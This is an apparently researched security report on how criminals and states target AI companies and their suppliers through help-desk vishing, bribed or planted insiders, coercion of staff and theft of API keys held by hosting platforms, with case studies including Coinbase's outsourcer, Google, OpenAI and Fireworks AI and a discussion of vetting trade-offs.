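The calls were already widespread in January. The security firm Silent Push found about 100 large companies among the targets of one campaign against Okta sign-ins, according to TechRadar's *Massive identity theft campaign targeting Okta single sign-on*. KnowBe4's *Extortion Groups Are Using Phishing Kits to Automate Their Attacks* (2026) reports that by May another firm, Push Security, had linked more than 400 web domains to a phishing kit that several groups used, and had counted hundreds of targeted organisations since August 2025.

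Financial firms were a major target over the summer. Goodwin's *Hackers Are Calling* (2026) cites Google research from early August that found dozens of prominent American financial institutions among the recent targets, including private equity firms and hedge funds. Google attributes those calls to a group it labels UNC6671. The security company Arctic Wolf tracks very similar activity as PREY-0058. RH-ISAC's *Arctic Wolf Releases Cordial Spider/PREY-0058 Report of IT Help Desk Vishing* dates Arctic Wolf's findings to 4 September.

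PREY-0058 mostly calls directors, vice-presidents and other executives, along with some IT staff. Arctic Wolf found hundreds of web addresses that imitated real companies, mainly American ones. Help Net Security's *IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access* lists the main sectors as construction and engineering, healthcare and pharmaceuticals, property, finance and professional services.

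Once signed in, the attackers often start with the account pages that list the applications the employee can open. They then search shared files and mailboxes and download them in bulk, without encrypting anything. According to Arctic Wolf's *Active Cloud Data Theft and Extortion Campaign Targeting Microsoft 365*, an extortion message typically follows within hours of the theft and gives the victim 72 hours to respond. If a company keeps exported chatbot transcripts or system prompts in its shared folders, the attackers would take those too.

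By autumn the callers had turned towards hospitals. Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, monitors the web addresses that callers create to imitate each target. Its *Dialing for Data* (2026), summarised in IntelFusions' *Fake IT callers steal data from hospitals and law firms* (2026), shows that financial organisations appeared about twice as often as healthcare ones in August. Healthcare overtook finance in September, and the two tied for first in October. Australian organisations' share of the addresses rose from under 1% in September to about 13% in October. These shares reflect the attackers' preparations, not how many hospitals or banks lost data. Unit 42 also found that callers sometimes return to an organisation weeks after a failed attempt.

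The security companies Okta and ReversingLabs published separate reports on the most recent campaign on 23 November. Okta tracks a group it calls O-UNC-053, which has been active since March against companies in technology, healthcare, finance, retail and several other sectors. Until September, the group's victims appeared on the leak site of ShinyHunters, an extortion gang that publishes stolen data when a company refuses to pay. Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters-linked crew resurfaces on new leak site* reports that police arrested two alleged ShinyHunters affiliates in September and the site went offline. O-UNC-053 kept registering fake domains and began a legal-themed campaign in late October. On 16 November, the article adds, a new leak site named Inception appeared, listing companies whose names the group had put into fake domains six to 19 days earlier.

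Okta concludes that O-UNC-053 has "very likely" changed brands, though it can't say whether the group runs Inception or supplies another gang. Inception denies any link to ShinyHunters and attributes the similarities to commonly used domain and network services. The timing favours Okta's view, because shared services would not explain why the companies on the new site match O-UNC-053's earlier registrations.

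Infosecurity Magazine reports that ReversingLabs confirmed the phishing kit on 21 domains and attributed another 41 to the campaign with high confidence and four with medium confidence. The domains had no email configuration, so email filters had nothing to inspect. The kit also sent unintended visitors to the target company's real website or sign-in page, so a security employee who tested a suspicious address might see nothing wrong. Most of the phishing pages copied Okta's sign-in page, but the one for the carmaker Lucid Motors copied a different sign-in product, so the attackers had evidently checked what each target used.

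### Claimed victims and confirmed ones

By 21 November, Inception had listed seven American companies: AMD, Cigna Healthcare, Henry Schein, Paychex, PepsiCo, AutoZone and Lucid Motors. None had publicly confirmed a breach when Infobae reported the claims four days later, and Okta could not establish whether the published data was authentic. In early December, the group claimed to hold data on more than 751,000 AstraZeneca patients. The group had published no sample and AstraZeneca had not responded, according to Cybernews' *Hackers claim AstraZeneca attack, say patient and trial data stolen* (2026).

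The fake domains are even weaker evidence. ThreatRoundup's *Inception Crew Phones Staff Onto Fake ‘Legal’ Okta Logins* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the brands the domains imitated. This suggests that the callers prepared to target AI developers, but it doesn't show that anyone at those companies took a call or gave up a password.

ReliaQuest, a cybersecurity company, has confirmed that one of its employees fell for such a call. On 17 August its researchers publicly warned about ShinyHunters' calls. Five days later, attackers phoned several ReliaQuest employees, each time using the name of a real member of its security team. One employee entered a password on a fake page and approved a push prompt (Markovic, 2026, *ShinyHunters taunts ReliaQuest after its own employee falls for social engineering attack*). Each extra call gave the attackers another chance, as with repeated calls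 to a help desk.

ReliaQuest says the attackers could briefly view the employee's sign-in dashboard but could not open any of the applications on it, because those accepted only devices the company already trusted. ShinyHunters posted screenshots and claimed deeper access, which ReliaQuest denies.

Fewer details are available about other confirmed cases. According to the security firm Bridewell, the medical company Abbott attributes its breach to ShinyHunters and a voice-phishing attack on its Microsoft sign-in. Computer Weekly's *Wave of ShinyHunters vishing attacks spreading fast* links three breaches to the January calls. One of the three companies, the business-data firm Crunchbase, confirmed that hackers stole and leaked its files. Another, the music service SoundCloud, confirmed a breach but did not mention a phone call, so it is not certain that the thieves used one.

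### Callers who ask to control the computer

Some callers skip the fake page and ask the employee to start a remote-support session, in which a technician can see and control the employee's screen. *IR trends Q3 2026* (Johnson, 2026) describes several such cases that the incident-response team at Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, handled that quarter. Because real support staff use the same tools, neither the request nor the software looks suspicious. A passkey offers limited protection here because the attacker is using a computer where the employee has already signed in.

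One of these calls led to ransomware. The caller persuaded an employee to open Quick Assist, Microsoft's remote-help program, and the attackers later copied data over several days. Ransomware and its early stages made up 27% of the team's cases that quarter, up from at most 20% in each of the previous four quarters. Attackers got in through some form of phishing, including email, in 37% of cases with a known entry point, down from more than half the quarter before. The report therefore shows callers using a new approach, but not that phishing was growing overall.

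In *Fake IT help desk callers got by on little more than names*, Johnson told Help Net Security that the attackers seemed to know employees' names and email addresses and how IT support usually works. She saw no clear sign of deeper research. The attackers also contacted many kinds of staff, apparently looking for anyone who would let them in, so training only executives against PREY-0058 would have left many other employees unprepared.

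Many of these approaches come through Microsoft Teams, the workplace chat and calling service. Demboski reports in *Chaos in Teams vishing* that one group used Teams to target dozens of North American organisations between February and June 2026, and installed ransomware in several of the incidents.

### What the Mixpanel data offers an impostor

An attacker who wants to pose as an AI company needs to know who its customers are. In November 2025, an attacker obtained such information about OpenAI's customers from Mixpanel, an analytics firm. OpenAI had used Mixpanel to study visits to the website for its API, which lets other companies' programs use its models. Mixpanel traced the incident to a text-message phishing campaign. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says only that the attacker gained access to part of Mixpanel's systems and exported a dataset.

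The dataset may have included API users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers, operating systems, referring websites, and user or organisation IDs. It also covered a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted support tickets or signed in to the API website. The attacker did not breach OpenAI's own systems or get conversations, API requests, passwords, API keys, session tokens or payment details. OpenAI therefore saw no need for customers to change passwords or keys.

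The names and email addresses alone match what the callers in the Talos cases seem to have had. Attackers can often get those elsewhere, and Work Panel connects to a commercial database of employees' job titles and direct phone numbers. From the Mixpanel data, an attacker also learns that a particular person uses OpenAI's API and so may hold a key that the attacker can run up bills with. The data also includes an account ID that the person would expect only OpenAI to know. A caller who quotes the ID and reports a problem with the account has a believable reason to call and what sounds like proof of identity.

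Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November and gave OpenAI the dataset on 25 November, a day before OpenAI's announcement. An impostor could have used the data in those 16 days, before customers were warned. OpenAI told them to expect convincing phishing messages and said it never asks for passwords, API keys or verification codes by email, text or chat. Knowing this helps customers recognise a message that asks for credentials outright, but it helps less against a relay page, where they seem to be signing in as usual and no message asks for the code. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its other vendors, but neither step could recover the exported data.

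### Whether AI makes the calls more successful

Criminals use AI to prepare these attacks. Okta thinks one person probably built the Work Panel console with substantial AI assistance. The console lets attackers set up fake sites in a few clicks instead of hours. Talos first documented a specific AI tool in a confirmed phishing case in the first quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools* (2026). The attackers used Softr, an AI app builder, to make a fake email sign-in page without writing code.

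Humans still seem to do most of the talking on these calls. Google Cloud describes callers hired by UNC6671, and Work Panel is designed for a human caller. None of these investigations measures whether a synthetic voice, or an AI system that conducts the whole conversation, deceives more employees than a human caller. Incident records are poorly suited to measuring this because a success rate requires a count of failed calls, and employees who hang up on a stranger may never report the call. A fair test would randomly assign consenting companies' employees to human or AI callers and compare how many in each group gave up their credentials.

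AI could increase the number of stolen accounts even if it is no more persuasive than a human caller. As a made-up example, suppose a human caller succeeds with 5% of employees and an AI caller with 2%. The AI caller would take over more accounts if it made more than 2.5 times as many calls. Software could make many calls at once, while a hired caller must be paid and can speak to only one employee at a time.

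## Insiders who are bribed, threatened or hired under false names

Passkeys and identity checks do little against a bribed employee, who signs in as herself and opens records her job requires her to open. If the hypothetical insurer hires an outsourcer whose agents answer policyholders' questions and can read what policyholders told the claims assistant, a criminal can get that information by bribing one agent.

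### The bribes at Coinbase's outsourcer

On 15 May 2025, Coinbase, the largest cryptocurrency exchange in the United States, disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to copy customers' records. The criminals demanded $20 million to keep the theft quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests and convictions. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) traces some of the agents to a TaskUs office in Indore, India. TaskUs also works for OpenAI, but the Coinbase allegations do not concern that work.

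Criminals used the records to pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to hand over their cryptocurrency, which the records alone did not let them take. Coinbase says the theft of records affected more than 69,000 customers, but does not say how many of them lost money. It estimates the cost at between $180 million and $400 million, including repayments to customers.

A person claiming to be one of the hackers told Weiss and Roberts that one team bribed the agents and collected the data, others deceived the customers, and the groups split the proceeds. This person attributed the scheme to the Com, the network behind many of the help-desk calls. Two security researchers who had also been in contact with the person found the account credible. A source familiar with the agents' pay put it at $500 to $700 a month, and TaskUs declined to comment on the figure.

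*Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes the amended complaint of September 2025 from Coinbase customers who are suing TaskUs. The plaintiffs allege that one employee in Indore began selling data in September 2024, three months before the date Coinbase gives for the breach. She allegedly received $200 for each photograph of a customer's account, took up to 200 photographs on some days, and had data on more than 10,000 customers on her phone. The plaintiffs also say she and an accomplice recruited colleagues, including team leaders and operations managers.

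On those figures, she would have made $40,000 on each of her busiest days, or about five years' wages. That sounds implausible, but the buyers could perhaps have afforded it. Even Coinbase's lower estimate is about $2,600 per affected customer, thirteen times the alleged price of a photograph, although part of that money went to repairs, not the thieves.

TaskUs calls the allegations "entirely without merit". It says it found only two employees who stole data, dismissed them and immediately reported the matter to Coinbase. It also says the criminals targeted other outsourcers and Coinbase's own employees. In January 2025 TaskUs laid off 226 people who worked for Coinbase in Indore. The plaintiffs, citing a former employee, say TaskUs laid them off because it could not tell who was involved. They also accuse TaskUs of concealment because it dismissed the human resources team that was investigating.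 *TaskUs Trims Claims From Coinbase Breach Suit* (Perera, 2026) reports that a federal judge threw out some of the claims in July 2026. Coinbase has ended its relationship with TaskUs.

Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges* reports that the photographs allegedly showed names, addresses, balances, partial bank details and Social Security numbers. Photographing a screen is crude, but it bypasses software that blocks downloads and suspicious emails. The company's log records only that an agent opened a customer's account, which is a routine part of the job.

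Higher pay would make bribes less tempting, though probably not by enough. An agent who earns $600 a month and expects a year without work if the company catches her stands to lose $7,200. At the alleged price of $200 each, selling 36 photographs would cover the loss. If TaskUs had doubled her pay, she would have needed to sell 72. The prospect of prison adds to the risk, but a client may achieve more by letting agents open only the accounts of customers who have asked for help, so that each agent has less to sell.

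### What advertisements for insiders count

Criminals also look for insiders in public. *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises a study by Intel 471, a company that monitors criminal forums and messaging channels. Of the 85 records it analysed, 45 were attempts to recruit insiders. In another 15, someone claimed to have an insider capability, usually access, and in 12, someone advertised services that depended on an employee's privileges. Transport was the industry mentioned most often, in 19 leads, followed by technology with 17 and telecommunications with 15. Criminals wanted transport staff who could reroute shipments, and telecommunications staff who could move a victim's phone number to a new SIM card, which redirects any sign-in codes sent by text.

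The advertisers offered payment per task, a single price for data or access, or a share of the profits. Brokers earned fees for introductions. Neither side has much reason to trust the other, so some deals used escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the insider delivers. Some recruiters looked for people willing to apply for a job at the target organization and misuse it once hired.

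A study by TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, found a similar market with referral bonuses. ITPro's *The easiest way into a company isn't always through a vulnerability anymore* quotes some of the prices. Lifting a ban on a social media account costs $1,000 to $7,000, and one buyer offered $1,000 a day for a FedEx employee who could upload tracking information. Credentials for a government-linked platform sold for a few hundred dollars. None of these prices involves an AI company, but buyers want staff who can look up a customer, reset an account or approve an exception, and AI companies and their outsourcers employ such people too.

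These studies show what criminals want and roughly what they offer, but not how often anyone accepts. Recruiters can stop advertising once they find a willing employee, so successful ones may leave fewer posts than unsuccessful ones. Sellers who claim to have an insider may not have one. If the plaintiffs are right about Indore, colleagues recruited one another, which nobody watching a forum would have seen.

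The counts also depend heavily on where a company looks. BetaNews' *Cybercriminals recruit malicious insiders via the dark web* reports that NordStellar, another monitoring firm, found 25 posts seeking insiders in twelve months. Intel 471 counted 41 insider-related posts in 2025, of which 19 sought an insider, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are recruiting the people who hold cloud logins*. The difference between those 41 posts and the 85 records does not show that activity doubled, because the two counts may not cover the same sources or kinds of post. Much of the recruiting also moves to private channels, which TrendAI's *What cybercriminals look for in corporate insiders* gives as one explanation for why government insiders rarely appear in advertisements, along with weak demand and buyers' doubts that the sellers are genuine.

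ITPro cites a survey by Cifas, a British fraud-prevention body, in which one person in eight had sold company logins or knew somebody who had. The share who had sold logins themselves may be much smaller. If ten other people knew about each seller, and nobody knew more than one seller, about one seller in every 88 people would be enough to produce that result. Employers could more usefully count how many of their staff report being approached. TrendAI advises companies to prepare staff for such approaches, and employees who have never heard of them are less likely to report one.

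### Threats against staff and their families

In 2023 Microsoft described a criminal group it calls Octo Tempest, which overlaps with Scattered Spider. The group usually got in by deceiving employees and help desks or by buying stolen credentials. In rare instances, its members phoned and texted specific people, using their home addresses and relatives' names along with physical threats to get their work credentials. Microsoft doesn't say how many cases there were, and any count would probably be too low because frightened employees may not tell anyone.

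Stolen personal data makes such threats easier. According to Infosecurity Magazine, some Coinbase customers reportedly hired bodyguards after the breach because they feared kidnapping. Attackers could similarly use an AI company's staff directory, or its payroll supplier's files, to threaten an engineer with access to model weights.

States use insiders as well. In the Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*, American prosecutors accused two Twitter employees of giving Saudi officials private data about users, including dissidents and critics of the government. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, one of the two, Ahmad Abouammo, was also charged with giving the FBI false documents about payments from a Saudi official. A jury convicted him in August 2022. The case is evidence of a state paying an insider,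 not threatening one. A government could instead threaten an employee's relatives at home, which would be harder to document because the employee would have good reason to stay silent and the relatives might live beyond the reach of any police force that wanted to help them.

Bribery and coercion need partly different defences. A bribed employee gains from the arrangement and wants to hide it, so an employer has to rely on deterrence and detection. A coerced employee would usually prefer a way out, and heavier punishment may backfire, because an engineer who has given up one password under threat has a second reason to keep obeying if she expects to be dismissed and prosecuted for admitting it.

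Bribery can also turn into coercion. Once an employee has sold ten records, the buyer can threaten to expose her unless she supplies more. If her employer treats early confessions leniently, she has a reason to confess instead. But some employees might then take a bribe planning to confess later, so leniency should probably depend on coming forward before the employer finds out.

A coerced employee needs to be able to report to somebody outside her line of management, because her manager may be involved, as the Coinbase plaintiffs allege of team leaders at TaskUs. Reporting also has to lead to protection. The employer can involve the police, help her family move, and suspend her access while continuing to pay her. Suspension helps her because she can truthfully tell the person threatening her that she no longer has the access they want. But if the suspension looks like a punishment, other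 employees will learn not to report.

Limits on what any one person can do also discourage threats. If copying a model's weights takes two people's approval, an attacker has to threaten both, and either might go to the police. Microsoft recommends giving administrators their most powerful rights only for a fixed period when a task requires them. An employee threatened outside that period cannot use those rights immediately. These limits deter only attackers who know about them, so a company has some reason to publicise them.

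### Workers hired under other people's names

A planted insider has a valid account from the first day. The largest known programme places North Korean technology workers in remote jobs, mainly to earn foreign currency for the government. Federal News Network cites a United Nations estimate that the programme earns $250 million to $600 million a year, and reports that the FBI has more recently also seen workers steal sensitive data and credentials.

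The worker applies under a stolen, invented or borrowed identity. After the job offer, the employer sends a laptop to an address in the United States. A paid helper there keeps it switched on and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad, so the employer sees its own laptop connecting from an American home. The helper often keeps other employers' laptops there too, in what investigators call a laptop farm. Wages go into an account that the helper or the worker controls.

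In October 2026, the US Justice Department announced charges against 14 people. According to *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026), investigators searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized about 187 computers. The indictment alleges that two Americans and ten people in China held remote jobs at more than 70 companies between 2019 and 2025 and collected about $3 million. That is roughly $43,000 per company, so many of the jobs were probably short or part-time. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped the investigators, expects the raids to have only a limited effect.

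The scheme has changed because employers have become better at spotting fake applicants. An FBI advisory that Otto describes says the workers now pay US citizens to attend interviews and take drug tests for them. They look for helpers who are short of money, as criminals do when they bribe support agents. Some pass the work to freelancers in Pakistan, India and Nigeria. After dismissal, some workers have threatened their former managers or demanded money for stolen data, and have paid people to intimidate companies in person. An employer that discovers a planted worker therefore needs to consider the manager's safety as well as the worker's access.

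*Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* (Kapko, 2026) describes how John Allen Kurrle Jr., an American, let others apply for jobs using his name and top secret security clearance. They submitted at least 88 applications in 2025 and received nine offers, with salaries of $120,000 to $190,000. A California company hired one of them as a software engineer on a generative AI project for part of the US military, and sent a laptop to Kurrle's house in Virginia.

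The company then held a video call to confirm that its new engineer was eligible to work. The person on the screen did not match Kurrle's age or appearance. The company dismissed the engineer after 32 hours of onboarding, before any military work began. The best of the other jobs lasted three weeks and paid $4,800. Kurrle pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and awaits sentencing in January 2027. He accepts that the scheme probably benefited North Korea but says he did not know about the connection at the time.

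Kurrle's identity and clearance were genuine, so a search of official records would have supported the application. The video call worked because it tested whether the person doing the job was the person in the records. The FBI's account of paid stand-ins suggests how a scheme might adapt. If Kurrle had appeared on the call himself and then handed over the laptop, he would have passed the check. To catch this, an employer would need to repeat the call unannounced after the job began.

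AI tools make a false identity easier to maintain. Todd Hemmen, a senior FBI cyber official, said in July that North Korean workers use AI for CVs, identity documents, fake faces in video interviews and quick research on the job. Talos's incident-response team handled a case in which a person hired under false credentials had privileged access and installed two AI coding assistants, GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code. Help Net Security reports that investigators found no evidence of malicious activity or data theft, and the published account does not link the employee to North Korea.

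The case is still instructive because many honest developers install the same tools. This employee could copy code repositories and connect to databases, and a coding assistant running on the account could have done either much faster than a person. If the insurer hired such a developer to maintain its claims assistant, they could reach the system prompt and customer data with an ordinary work account and tools.

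Kapko writes that North Korea concentrates on contractor roles because they offer the least resistance. Hemmen also said that the FBI had just found a North Korean worker at a federal agency, and experts told Federal News Network that the worker was very likely a contractor. In an earlier case, a Maryland man let a North Korean in China do software work for the Federal Aviation Administration. At least 13 companies had hired the Maryland man, and several supplied his services to government agencies, which relied on someone else to vet him.

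### Insiders at Google and OpenAI

Employees of AI developers can take something valuable without using a false name. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on its AI supercomputers. From May 2022 to May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports more than 500 files, while NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* cites a later indictment that alleged more than 1,000. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them to train and run models.

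A few weeks after the uploads began, Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either. They also alleged that while he was in China promoting his company, an intern used his identification card at Google's offices to make it look as if Ding was at work.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires knowing or intending that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September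 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the remaining counts, saying that the standard range of up to six months did not reflect the seriousness of the theft. Ding is appealing. The US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The ruling removes Ding from any count of espionage convictions, but Google lost the same files whether or not he meant to help the Chinese government.

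The second case is unresolved. On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* describes the criminal complaint. On 30 September somebody found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. According to the complaint, office cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room about six times that month, although he was not authorized to enter it. OpenAI put a camera in the room, which allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. The complaint does not specify what he intended to do with any recordings.

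OpenAI dismissed Alfozan and says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. On 6 November he pleaded not guilty to a single charge of intercepting oral communications. The charge carries a maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Wall Street Journal.

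Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit Alfozan for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, and that he and his family had one-way tickets to the country for 12 October. Metz and Mekelburg, in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, report his lawyers' response that his wife had to leave the United States by that date under immigration rules and had since got permission to return. The lawyers also say that he was about to start parental leave and become an American citizen. A judge refused bail after questioning the Saudi consulate's offer to pay the whole bond. None of this shows that Saudi Arabia directed the recording, and the charge does not require prosecutors to prove that it did.

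If the allegations are true, the device would have bypassed all of OpenAI's controls on accounts and files. Executives discuss unreleased models and security weaknesses aloud, and an employee who cannot open the relevant documents may still be able to get into the room where those conversations happen.

### Vetting before and after hiring

Employers can ask whether an applicant is who they claim to be, whether their history gives cause for concern, and whether they are likely to misuse the job later. Identity checks settle the first question fairly well, and background checks partly settle the second. Nobody can reliably predict later misuse, which was the problem in the cases at Coinbase's outsourcer and at Google, where Ding's uploads began about three years after he was hired.

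Identity checks are the cheapest safeguard to improve. An employer can compare the applicant's face with an official document, ask a former employer or university to confirm the applicant's history, and hand over the laptop in person. An in-person handover is especially difficult for a worker who lives abroad, though they could pay a stand-in to attend. A former FBI official told Federal News Network that agencies should consider extending parts of the hiring process for cleared staff, including fingerprinting and several forms of identity verification, to other roles. Donald Blersch, a former government official who now advises a risk-assessment company, wants stronger identity checks for support staff with access to sensitive systems, though he says the aim is not to give everybody a clearance.

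In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose enhanced background checks for jobs at AI developers with access to sensitive AI capabilities, because foreign intelligence services may try to recruit the people in those jobs. Their agenda draws on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. The ten areas those experts rated most important include hardware to protect model weights and better sharing of information about incidents, but not vetting. That ranking makes sense if vetting misses people who become a threat after they are hired, since tamper-resistant hardware protects against thieves whatever their background.

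A clearance-like system would also need government help. A private company can search court records and call referees, but it cannot ask an intelligence service whether an applicant has met a foreign agent. Gekker and colleagues estimate that it will be at least five years before AI developers can withstand the most capable states, and even then only with government help, including counterintelligence support to detect infiltration. Official clearances also have limits, since Kurrle held one and it made his identity more useful to the people who used his name.

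Screening also flags many innocent people. If one in 1,000 remote applicants were a plant, a screen that caught 90% of plants and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else would flag nine of the ten plants and about 500 honest people among 10,000 applicants. An employer that rejected everyone flagged would turn away some 55 honest applicants for each plant it stopped. One that invited them to a further check in person would lose far fewer. In its October advisory, the FBI similarly warns that blunt filters would exclude qualified applicants, and it recommends layered checks throughout employment.

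Cost matters most at the outsourcers, where pay is lowest. A $300 check is trivial compared with the salaries Kurrle's associates were offered, but it is half the monthly wage of a support agent who earns $600. Support offices also tend to replace staff often, so the outsourcer would pay repeatedly. A client could pay to check the few agents who can reset accounts or read conversations, and give everyone else less access.

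Privacy objections are strongest against continuing checks on employees' money, health and family. Debt is relevant because people who recruit insiders look for financial strain. But an employee who expects to lose her access over a debt has a reason to hide it, and a blackmailer can use that secret against her. Vetting files also create a risk because they can be stolen. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen millions of its background-investigation records, which contained the kind of information that helps someone choose whom to bribe or threaten.

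Rejecting applicants by nationality is a poor substitute for these measures. It is unfair to the great majority who would never steal anything. A rule excluding Chinese citizens would have kept Ding out of Google, but it would also have kept out every honest Chinese engineer there. American law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. Screening by nationality would also miss much of the threat, since Kurrle is American, as are two of the people charged in October, and the North Korean workers apply under American names because employers trust those names.

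Suspicion of foreign staff also weakens protection against coercion. Employees with relatives living under an authoritarian government are among those most exposed to threats, and their employer relies on them to report any they receive. They are less likely to do so if they believe they will lose their job for mentioning a relative abroad. An employer can avoid this by basing checks on the access a job gives, so that everyone who can copy the weights goes through the same vetting wherever they were born.

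## Keys and tokens that vendors hold

An intruder who copies a key that a supplier stores for its customers doesn't need to bribe or fool any of the customers' employees. Suppose the insurer runs its claims assistant on a hosting platform, a company that runs other companies' programs online. Each time a policyholder asks a question, the assistant sends it to a model along with the insurer's API key, so the platform has to keep the key where the assistant can read it.

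### Why suppliers store their customers' keys

Developers try to keep keys out of their code, which colleagues and contractors may read. They usually store the keys on the hosting platform as environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* describes this practice at Railway, a hosting platform for developers. The same settings often include database passwords and cloud credentials, so an intruder who can read one program's settings may get much more than the AI key.

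Gateways collect even more keys in one place. The security company Brandefense points out that LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, stores a key for every model provider its owner uses. Someone who takes over the gateway gets all of them. If the gateway runs on a hosting platform, the platform holds the same keys.

Platforms generally encrypt these settings in storage, which protects them if someone steals a copy of the database. But the platform has to decrypt them whenever it starts a customer's program, so some internal account or machine must be able to decrypt them for many customers. A thief who controls that account or machine can get all of those customers' keys, rather than only the ones they would get by breaking into the insurer.

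Cleaning up after a breach is slow because only the company that issued a key can cancel it. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Fireworks AI warned its customers after its breach that deleting a key from the platform does not cancel it. Every affected customer has to revoke its keys at each provider, create new ones and update the programs that use them. If some customers miss the platform's email about the breach, an intruder expelled within a day may still have working keys for weeks.

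### The two intrusions at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI, an inference provider with more than 10,000 customers, detected a breach on 6 October 2026. An intruder had used internal Fireworks credentials to read environment variables from model evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. According to Infobae, the company said in its first bulletin that it had no evidence that the intruder had reached models, training data or queries.

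The company's update of 9 November was worse. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks had hired Unit 42 to investigate, and that the investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that wanted money. The group took account and billing information along with customers' keys and other credentials. ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* adds that the intruders also accessed "incomplete model weights and datasets" from a limited number of customers. Incomplete weights are probably hard to use, but part of a customer file still exposes the customers listed in it.

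The second intrusion came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. Criminals attacked the provider on 23 October. The next day they used it to reach those machines and ran an unauthorised program, which exposed more customer data. Greig reports that they reached material including internal Fireworks data, invoices, payment history and datasets. Bloomberg's sources put the total at tens of thousands of files, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*.

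Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* reports that Fireworks revoked and replaced credentials, removed privileges that accounts did not need, and made it harder to create new credentials without permission. It is unclear how the intruders obtained the first credentials. Cybernews attributes them to an employee, while other accounts call them only "internal". If they belonged to a person, someone may have deceived or bribed that person, or infected their computer. If they belonged to a program, they may have leaked from code or from another supplier. Customers can't judge whether the fixes address the cause until they know which it was. It is also unclear which cloud provider the criminals attacked in October, and whether the same group carried out both intrusions.

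### What the thieves took from Uber and Notion

Uber had set up a cloud storage area for Fireworks' work and given Fireworks credentials to it. On 7 October the intruders used those credentials to copy images of drivers' licences and the text extracted from the images, including names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. Uber's security team oversaw the storage area, but its alerts did not trigger because the credentials were valid. ITPro, citing Uber's filing in Iowa, reported at least 16,236 affected drivers across several states. Инк, a Russian business magazine, later reported that Uber was notifying almost 150,000 drivers.

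Fireworks detected the malicious activity on 6 October, a day before the intruders reached Uber's data, but did not tell Uber until 9 October. Uber then cut its connections with the company, and by 13 October it had established that the intruders had accessed its data, according to CNA's *Uber says US drivers' license data stolen in data breach*. If Fireworks had told Uber on the first day, Uber might have revoked the credentials in time. The credentials opened only the storage area made for Fireworks, a precaution that protected Uber's other systems.

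Intruders stole data that Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had sent to Fireworks. Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models and to classify conversations with its AI assistant for Insights, a feature that shows companies how their staff use AI. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the intruders obtained chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and that most of the transcripts could not be attributed to anyone. The transcripts had no authors' names or workspace IDs. *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (UA.News) notes that they did contain whatever users had typed, so the intruders also got any passwords or API keys that users had pasted in.

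Notion's own systems stayed secure. Revoking a key after the theft would not have helped, because the transcripts were already on Fireworks' machines. Notion could have reduced the loss only by sending less text or having Fireworks delete it sooner. It has since disabled Insights, stopped using Fireworks to run models, and deleted what it had stored there. A third customer, the coding-tool company Cursor, says a key it had given Fireworks was the starting point for a malicious extension in Cursor's own store.

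### Fifteen platforms in a few weeks

Fireworks was one of many. In *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) of Wiz, a cloud-security company owned by Google, listed nine platforms that had disclosed security incidents during October. Wiz's list had grown to 15 by mid-November, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. The platforms include hosting companies, coding tools and Brev, a service from the chipmaker Nvidia.

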